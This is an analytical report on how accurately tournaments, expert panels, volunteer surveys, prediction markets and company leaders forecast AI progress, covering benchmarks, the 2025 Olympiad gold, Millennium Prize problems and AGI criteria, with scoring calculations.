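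With 169 people, the study could easily have missed a weak correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views of the long run, since a correlation below about 0.15 would not be statistically significant. Luck in the accuracy scores would also make any real correlation look smaller. If luck accounted for half of the variation in measured accuracy over 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35, which is still large enough to detect. The data are therefore consistent with a slight tendency either way, but not with accurate forecasters clearly favouring one view of the long run.

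Many of the near-term questions also provide little evidence about which group is right about extinction by 2100. Experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about that risk, but they often gave similar answers about the next few years, so outcomes in a year like 2024 often can't favor one group over the other.

Karger and colleagues interpret this pattern unfavourably to the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and who overestimated how worried other people were. That would fit people who look for evidence to confirm what they already believe, and who do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. The same evidence also fits a more charitable reading, in which these participants expect ordinary progress for a few years but think that AI will eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. Their forecasts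 would then differ from other people's only at long range.

The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks don't show that they were also right to think AI more dangerous than the superforecasters did. A forecast of extinction depends on much besides the speed of progress, including how governments respond and whether people could win a conflict with an AI system, and superforecasters may know more about some of that. The benchmark results justify giving AI specialists more weight than superforecasters on questions about AI capabilities two or three years away. They are a much weaker reason to favour the specialists' forecasts for 2100, and the superforecasters' good record in geopolitics is no stronger a reason to favour theirs.

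The next large batch of XPT questions settles in 2030, when the Institute can check whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" is therefore nine times as likely on the experts' forecast, while a "no" is only about 1.09 times as likely on the superforecasters' (99% against 91%). It would take about 26 independent "no" results at these odds to give as much evidence for the superforecasters as one "yes" would give for the experts.

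## Two groups forecasting AI benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Two more groups have forecast AI benchmarks since the 2022 tournament, with very different results. In one, 421 volunteers predicted what would happen by the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. The other, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has answered monthly surveys since June 2025. The organisers of both report medians without extremizing the answers or weighting people by track record, so the pooling rule can't explain much of the difference in results.

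### The AI Digest volunteers

AI Digest found most of its volunteers through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the volunteers expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Three quarters of the volunteers thought there was more than a 10% chance that such intelligence would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

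Some of the starting levels below jumped while the survey was open because OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
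| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

A score of 0 on RE-Bench matches the performance of the starting code, and a score of 1 matches human experts. On the four benchmarks that use percentages, the volunteers' forecasts were off by about 10 percentage points on average. Their forecasts were much too low on Cybench and OSWorld, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost exactly right on FrontierMath.

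Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that volunteers wrote. Many who forecast low scores on Cybench had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would show how useful the companies' models are for cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, some people reasoned that scores approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. That is often true, but scores on this benchmark stopped at 81%.

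The FrontierMath forecast owed some of its accuracy to luck. The median forecast from people who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median from people who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. These errors cancelled when all the answers were combined into one median.

Measurement problems affect some of the other results. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the RE-Bench question was about the best score on the original seven tasks, but the final figure is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI later corrected the year's best OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, and the correction doubled the volunteers' error.

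Revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The survey gave respondents a baseline that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times that baseline. The same growth from the correct total would have given about $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure may account for 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, which hardly anyone had expected.

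The volunteers also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had said 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category.

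More than a third of respondents added a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. But everyone was forecasting the same five results, so 81% is a much less precise measure of calibration than several hundred ranges would suggest. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

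### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute built its panel from people policymakers would probably consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the same questions.

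Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and detailed resolution criteria. For most quantities, panelists forecast the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Experts earn about $167 a survey, and the Institute also pays for accuracy under proper scoring rules, which makes the panel a cross between an expert survey and a prediction poll. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90.

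Experts with ties to the effective altruism movement made up 14% of the people invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The Institute weights the answers to correct for these imbalances, so its expert figures are weighted medians. Murphy and colleagues report that the weights barely change the results.

| Question | When asked | Experts' median | Best result so far |
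|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath by 2030 | Mid-2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

The FrontierMath result comes from Todd, a member of the panel. The median member of the public had expected only 50% by 2030. Some of the rise may come from corrections to the test, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Even so, AI passed the experts' figure for 2030 about four years early.

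LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming at the level of international contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the benchmark's hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

That test set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the post pointed out, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher. Todd gives a higher top score for the end of 2025, 53%, though his figure may refer to a different model or set of problems. On a set of 15, it would mean eight correct answers, which is very unlikely to be luck.

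The time-horizon forecasts also became outdated quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest METR time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left in the year, the time horizon had to grow only about 10% more to reach the experts' median.

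Experts also gave the METR time horizon at 80% success an even chance of reaching eight hours by the end of 2030. Combined with their median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, this implies about one and a quarter doublings in four years, so the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about three years. The two medians come from separate questions, so no single expert necessarily expected this slowdown, but it suggests that many panelists expected the recent pace to end soon.

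Superforecasters were less cautious here, with a median of 2028 for eight hours, and they also put AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. Panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale in 2025 and again in this survey. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level and the experts' by 0.20. The gap between the two groups, which was clear in the 2022 tournament, may be closing.

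### How much the choice of people explains

The two records are not directly comparable, because organisers graded the volunteers when their questions fell due, while most of the panel's questions are still open. When a question asks for the highest score by 2030, a forecast can be shown to be too low before then, but not too high. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and if that is far too many, it can't be counted as an error for years. Early grading therefore makes the panel look more biased towards slow progress than it may be.

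A calibrated forecaster expects half of all results to land above the median, so a result there is not in itself a mistake. The size of the misses is more informative. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for FrontierMath in 2030, but AI scored above 90% in 2026.

FrontierMath also comes closest to allowing a direct comparison of the two groups. The volunteers' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The typical panelist therefore expected a lower score than the volunteers did, despite having at least half a year of extra news and forecasting a date one year later. Both differences should have raised the panel's forecast, so they can't explain why it was lower.

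The background material might explain a little of the difference between the two groups. The volunteers' starting figure for o3 came from OpenAI's own test, whereas Epoch AI measured a lower score, about 19%. Anyone who started from Epoch AI's figure would naturally forecast a lower score.

Another of the panel's questions shows how much a starting figure can matter. Panelists were told that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but a revised estimate later put the 2024 figure at about 4.1%. Most of them expected 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual share as 5.7%. Their forecast was too low even though they expected the share to double, which is faster growth than the revised figures show.

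So the choice of forecasters probably did matter, but it is hard to say which of their traits made the difference. Technical training doesn't seem to explain it, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Believing that human-level AI is near doesn't seem to explain it either. Volunteers who expected it by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the other volunteers but scored about equally well (p = 0.39). Perhaps the volunteers followed benchmarks more closely than the panel did, since people who sign up through a newsletter about AI progress are likely to know last month's scores, which a prominent economist may not have seen.

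The comparison also can't show that the aggregation rule matters less than the people forecasting, because it used the same rule throughout. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, switching from the median to the mean nearly doubled one of the ten-year probabilities. One small piece of evidence does suggest that the people matter more. On Metaculus, 22 forecasters answered *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a question that the survey's own community contributed, and their combined estimate was 42.4%. That was within three points of the volunteers' median, even though Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. But some of those forecasters may have updated late in the year, when the question was easier.

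The usual aggregation formulas would not have helped much with the panel's biggest misses. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was 23%, well above the average in every group but still far below the actual result of 33%. To reach that figure, a formula would have had to give most of the weight to people whose forecasts were even higher than his. Weighting panelists by track record could in principle do that once enough AI questions had resolved. The Institute says it looks forward to finding out which panelists were most accurate and what else they believe.

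AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new survey with AI Digest, covering benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The survey's forecasts and several of the panel's can be checked at the end of 2026, which should allow a fairer comparison.

### Company leaders and the AI 2027 scenario

In October 2026 Todd graded a wider range of forecasters on the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total reached $100 billion in July. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts on the panel, three were within his range and two were much too slow. His forecast of a six-hour METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, about double the panel's medians, seemed on track.

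Company leaders were the main group that predicted progress too early, though Todd thinks they were only slightly off. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent public predictions and judged four wrong. Three of the four came from company leaders, who predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), be smarter than any human (Elon Musk) and join the workforce as agents (Sam Altman of OpenAI). The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Its verdicts can also be compatible with Todd's, because a yes/no grade treats a milestone that comes six months late the same as one that never comes. A leader whose predictions take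 up to three times as long as stated to come true will miss most deadlines but may still be closer on timing than a panel that predicted 2030.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than any of the pooled forecasts. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Its creators graded their own predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario for each prediction, and concluded that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall.

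That grade depends heavily on how AI Futures Project combines the predictions. Averaging by category gives between 0.58 and 0.66, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Averaging by category is sensible because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and the group did not want one subject to count for nearly half the grade. But the choice of method determines whether the predictions look much too fast or slightly too fast.

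The individual results varied widely. SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months late, but its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. METR time horizons at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the scenario's model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the original graph, which contained an error. Todd later estimated that overall progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts on his list. The scenario describes the course of events its creators thought most likely, not their median forecast, which was later.

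### Benchmarks that rise together

Most of these grades come from a single period of fast progress. Epoch AI notes that scores on the volunteers' five benchmarks are quite strongly correlated across models, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. The five results, like the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, are therefore much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than the same number of independent results would be.

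Suppose that the surprises on *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other. For judging whether a group leans too high or too low overall, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks are worth 1.7 independent ones. A hundred would be worth just under two, so adding more benchmarks from the same year hardly helps.

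This can make a lucky group look skilled. Two groups could be equally skilled, with one always forecasting higher and each result equally likely to fall closer to either group's forecast. If five results are independent, the group with the higher forecasts has a 3% chance of being closer on all of them. That chance rises to 17% if the surprises follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, and to 50% if they are perfectly correlated. The group with the lower forecasts has the same chance of being closer on all five, which would happen in a year of slow progress.

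The same reasoning applies to the panel. If the METR time horizon at 80% success ends 2026 above 3.4 hours, as Todd's forecast implies, all three results in the panel's table will be above the experts' medians. If the results have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a perfectly calibrated group would see this one time in four. The direction of the misses is therefore weak evidence that the panel is biased, and the case against the panel depends on how large they were.

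The volunteers are somewhat harder to dismiss as merely bullish, because some of their forecasts were too high and others too low. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and for public concern about technology were too high.

Comparing the benchmarks with each other also removes some of the effect of a fast year. The volunteers expected gains from the post-o3 levels of about 36 points on OSWorld, 27 on Cybench and 16 each on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The actual gains were 48, 47, 9 and 17. They correctly predicted which two benchmarks would rise most, which general optimism can't explain. Part of this was easy because SWE-bench Verified was already at 72% and had the least room to improve.

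Questions that depend on more than the AI models would be a better test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, forecasts that self-driving cars will provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the experts' median of 7.3%. Mayland expects manufacturing and city-by-city regulation to limit the cars' use even if the technology keeps improving. If the bullish forecasters have done well only because AI models improved quickly, the cautious ones could be more accurate on questions like this.

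## How each method forecast two milestones in mathematics

Most of the groups compared so far answered different questions at different times, but two achievements in mathematics allow a closer comparison because several methods had forecast at least one of them. In July 2025, AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the best high school students. In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

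### The Olympiad gold medal

Olympiad contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of five complete solutions. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an unreleased model had scored 35, and Google announced the same score for its own model two days later. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both were general-purpose language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language and solved every problem except the sixth. In 2024 Google's more specialised system scored 28, a silver-medal score, but took longer than the contest allows.

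The earliest forecasts date from 2022. The scores below count the July 2025 result as a "yes".

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Years ahead | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | February 2022 | "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in 2022–2025 | 3.4 | 8% | 0.85 | −2.53 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | February 2022 | The same | 3.4 | 16% | 0.71 | −1.83 |
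| Manifold traders | Early 2022 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges such a gold | About 3.4 | 40% | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | October 2022 | AI wins a gold medal by 2025 | 2.7 | 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.77 |
| 2022 tournament, experts | October 2022 | The same | 2.7 | 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.45 |

Christiano and Yudkowsky are both AI safety researchers, and Christiano had been at the 2008 Olympiad. They settled on their probabilities in an exchange in November 2021, and Christiano restated them as a public bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano's first estimate was below 4%. Within the week he looked up past problems and medal thresholds and doubled his estimate, without any news about AI. He later called his first estimate a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are.

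They staked reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if it didn't:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano agreed with critics that this was too large a change to base on one question that neither man had studied carefully.

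The Manifold price scored best of the 2022 forecasts, but perhaps not because the traders knew more. One trader had pushed the new market down from 58% to 40% and still thought the price far too high, but didn't want to lock up more play money for years. Anyone who agreed with Christiano's 8% could buy "no" at 60 cents and expect to get back 92, a return of about 13% a year. An active trader might beat that on short questions, so the price could stay at 40% even if most traders thought a gold medal unlikely.

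Only the tournament allows a clean comparison between groups, because its experts and superforecasters answered the same question by the same date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. The superforecasters' probability was also far below Christiano's, though they forecast eight months later, after Google's Minerva had set its record on the MATH benchmark. They had three Olympiads left to consider instead of four, but the one that had passed was the least likely to produce a gold. The AI Impacts surveys can't be included in this comparison because they had no Olympiad question.

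Alexander Wei, who later led the team behind OpenAI's gold-medal model, also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In 2021 he forecast that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. AI passed that score in 2022.

### A price that fell before the answer came

The price on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* rose sharply after Google's silver-medal result in July 2024. It was around 70% that autumn and reached 85% in about January 2025, after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. It was still 80% in April, but fell to 58% in June and 45% on 12 July. A week later, OpenAI announced a gold-medal result, which raised the price to 93%. Christiano confirmed the result and the market settled as "yes".

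Prices usually become more accurate as settlement approaches, but here the Brier score worsened from 0.02 in January to 0.30 a week before the answer. Traders had some reason for doubt, because leading models had scored below 5% that spring on the US Olympiad, which also requires full proofs. A newer Google model soon scored about 25%, well below the level needed for gold.

The result also depended on which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth, which neither model solved, was much harder than anything AI had solved before. With two problems like the sixth, both companies would have missed gold. Christiano had expected that a gold would most likely come in a year with favourable problems, and gave only a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem, usually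 the sixth, in any of the four years.

A price of 45% just before such an event may therefore have been reasonable. A forecast of 2.3% is harder to defend on these grounds, because luck with the problems can also help AI, and there were three chances for that to happen.

### One gold medal, several settlements

Neither company's model competed as an ordinary contestant. Whether either model "won gold" depended on rules written years earlier, and under some of those rules the answer was no.

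Christiano's rules were fairly permissive. He accepted ordinary proofs and formal ones, which a computer can check. The AI had to keep to the contest's time limits, and only fully correct solutions counted. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, but it could grade its own work if the grading looked defensible. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions, whereas OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. If the rules had required official grading, only Google's result would have counted.

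The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team that might not win bronze under exam conditions could reliably reach gold if it had several days per problem, worked together, submitted only its best attempts or withdrew silently when it failed. He declined to comment on results whose method the companies had not disclosed in advance. His objection weakens comparisons between the models and the students more than the forecasting result, since several of the forecasting questions had rules against these advantages.

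Other questions required people outside the company to have access to the AI. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) settled as "no" on 29 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement. The July results also did not meet the open-source condition in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, so that question remained unanswered. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a private bet on nearly the same terms as Metaculus but without the open-source condition, and the July results satisfied it.

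Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows a real-money contract, with about $1 million in trading, that would pay "yes" if any AI won a gold medal by the end of 2025. But the contract relied on two prize contests, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, to declare a winner. In the last recorded trades, "no" sold for 99.9 cents. A researcher who pooled market prices without reading the rules would count this contract as an accurate forecast that AI would not reach gold, and the Manifold contract as a forecast that it would.

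Differences in wording can also look like differences between methods. In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was July 2026, with a 25% chance by March 2025. Linear interpolation between those points gives about 31% by July 2025, while Manifold's price was around 70%. This gap between the market and the prediction poll may reflect wording. The next spring, a Manifold trader noticed a similar gap, between 70% on Manifold and 30% on real-money markets, and was told that the real-money contracts were probably about open-source AI.

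Even two Manifold markets without that condition gave different probabilities. In April 2025, Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* listed the market tied to Christiano and Yudkowsky at 80% and *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered the 2025 contest, at 68%. In June they were at 58% and 45%. The second market required a report within a month of the contest. The first would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged a success, and Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which some traders took to allow later attempts or older Olympiads.

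Christiano ruled in early 2025 that he would judge only by that year's contest and accept only an AI built before it. Manifold had by then closed a cash-prize version of the market because its resolution criteria were not good enough, according to a reply to a trader.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

Six of the seven problems were still open at the start of September 2026. That month AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI published the result.

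On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in a November paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The other half of the problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was also proved with AI that month.

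These are the main forecasts, scored on the assumption that the Navier–Stokes solution counts.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Years to deadline | Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | None set | About 2054 | | |
| Expert panel, median | August–September 2025 | AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one by the end of 2027 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
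| Expert panel, median | August–September 2025 | The same by the end of 2030 | 5.3 | 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| Expert panel, median | August–September 2025 | The same by the end of 2040 | 15.3 | 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | About 0.5 | 5% | 0.90 | −3.00 |

The survey figure comes from Todd, whose own forecast was a 7% chance by December 2027. The survey has no Brier score because it reports a date, but the researchers' median forecast was a wait of about 30 years, and the actual wait was 21 months. The panel was closer. Its medians of 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040 imply an even chance by about mid-2038, some 16 years before the survey's median date. But the panel answered eight or nine months after the survey, when AI had already won the Olympiad golds, and its question required AI only to assist. It is therefore unclear how much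 of the 16-year difference comes from better forecasters.

The 5% forecast from summer 2026, which Alexander reports, has the worst score in the table. It scored worse than the panel's 10% by the end of 2027 because it covered only about half a year. The panel's forecast was actually more pessimistic. If the chance of a solution is constant over time, 5% in half a year amounts to about 10% a year, while the panel's forecast amounts to about 4.5% a year.

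### How close the panel was to the base rate

Murphy and colleagues describe how panelists reached their answers. Many with low forecasts started from the record, in which mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. A constant rate of one solution every 25 years gives a probability of at least one within *t* years of

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/25}$$

The record implies a 9% chance of a solution of any kind by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The panel's median forecasts for a solution to which AI contributed were 10%, 20% and 60%. The first two are close to the record's rates, so only the 2040 forecast suggests that the panel expected AI to speed things up much.

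The experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and a tenth gave about 45% or more even for 2027. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and that people would see it within a year or a year and a half. Others dismissed statements by companies, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. A competitor of DeepMind produced the solution about two months after Hassabis's year and a half had passed. One mathematician on the panel argued that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while Millennium problems can take a whole career. That difference was real, but the Millennium solution came only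 14 months after the Olympiad milestone.

Pooling the panel's answers differently would have changed the score a little. The published percentiles suggest a mean of roughly 15% for 2027, which would lower the Brier score from 0.81 to about 0.72. Extremizing the median with the Good Judgment Project's exponent of 1.5 would cut the forecast to under 4% and raise the score to 0.93. Choosing different forecasters would hardly have helped either, because experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The superforecasters trailed by a wide margin on the Olympiad question but not on this one.

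### What two successes can show

These tables include only milestones that AI reached, which favours the forecasters who gave the highest probabilities. Someone who gave 90% to every proposed mathematical milestone would beat every forecaster here. Judging how good the forecasters were would also require scoring their forecasts for milestones that AI did not reach on time.

The two milestones also cannot show which of the three methods forecasts best, because no group was scored on both. The researcher survey covered only the Millennium problems, and the forecasts cited here from the 2022 tournament and Manifold concern only the Olympiad. The expert panel began after AI had almost reached Olympiad gold. Even for the same milestone, the forecasts often differ in date, wording or both.

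The results are better evidence that experts in general expected progress in mathematics to come later than it did. The tournament's experts gave the gold medal an 8.6% chance, and the panel's experts gave a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 a 10% chance. With well-calibrated forecasts, both events would happen less than 1% of the time if they were independent, and 8.6% of the time if they were as closely related as possible. Two such misses are also less surprising when picked out afterwards from dozens of forecasts than when the two questions are named in advance.

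The Olympiad result favours the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by 3.7 to 1. A reader who began undecided between the two groups would still see about a one in five chance that the superforecasters had the better forecast.

### What counts as solving a Millennium problem

The panel's question counts it as a success if AI finds a solution, or if people who find one testify that AI gave them substantial assistance. For assistance to count, most of a group of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. Panelists with high forecasts tended to think that any meaningful help would count, while those with low forecasts applied the question's stricter wording.

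A question listed on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) is harder to satisfy because it requires an AI "operating independently" to solve a problem or show that it is undecidable, followed by peer-reviewed publication. Heavy human guidance could rule a solution out, and a slow journal could delay a "yes" by years. The researcher survey's milestone is easier to satisfy because the survey gave the Millennium problems only as an example of an unsolved problem. Solving half of the Yang–Mills problem might satisfy the survey but would not count as solving a Millennium problem on the panel's terms.

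Clay's rules require at least two years between the publication of a proof and the award of the prize, and more than seven years passed in the only case so far, the Poincaré conjecture. Many panelists with low forecasts thought this delay made the milestone nearly impossible by 2027, or even by 2030. But the panel's criteria require only credible reports by the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, so these panelists seem to have forecast the award instead of the event in the question.

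If the question required the award, the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 could not count before September 2028. The panel's 10% forecast for the end of 2027 would then be excellent, with a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.81. Even under the actual criteria, the answer for 2027 depends on how soon the Clay Institute reports on the proof, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

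## Questions about AGI whose wording decides the answer

AGI has no accepted test, whereas mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as solving a Millennium problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Anyone who wants a forecast that can be scored has to replace AGI with a list of conditions, and forecasters then predict those conditions rather than AGI itself.

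### Metaculus's two lists

Metaculus opened the two best-known questions of this kind in 2020: *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the weak question, and *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the stronger one. Both require a single system integrated enough, for instance, to explain its reasoning on a test question, so a bundle of specialised programs would not count.

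| Question | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reliably pass a Turing test as hard as the Loebner Prize's silver-medal contest | The prize no longer exists |
| Weak | Score 90% on a robust Winograd test (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Probably met |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Skill met, training data unknown |
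| Weak | Learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No known success by a general system |
| Stronger | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Apparently untried |
| Stronger | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or equivalent, from instructions | Apparently untried |
| Stronger | Average 90% on MMLU | Probably met |
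| Stronger | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer each | Probably within reach |

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thinks the video game is the only unmet condition for weak AGI, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. The SAT condition is less settled than he suggests. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so school mathematics is no obstacle, but its developers would also have to show that it trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* doubted that anyone would remove SAT questions from a training run "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria".

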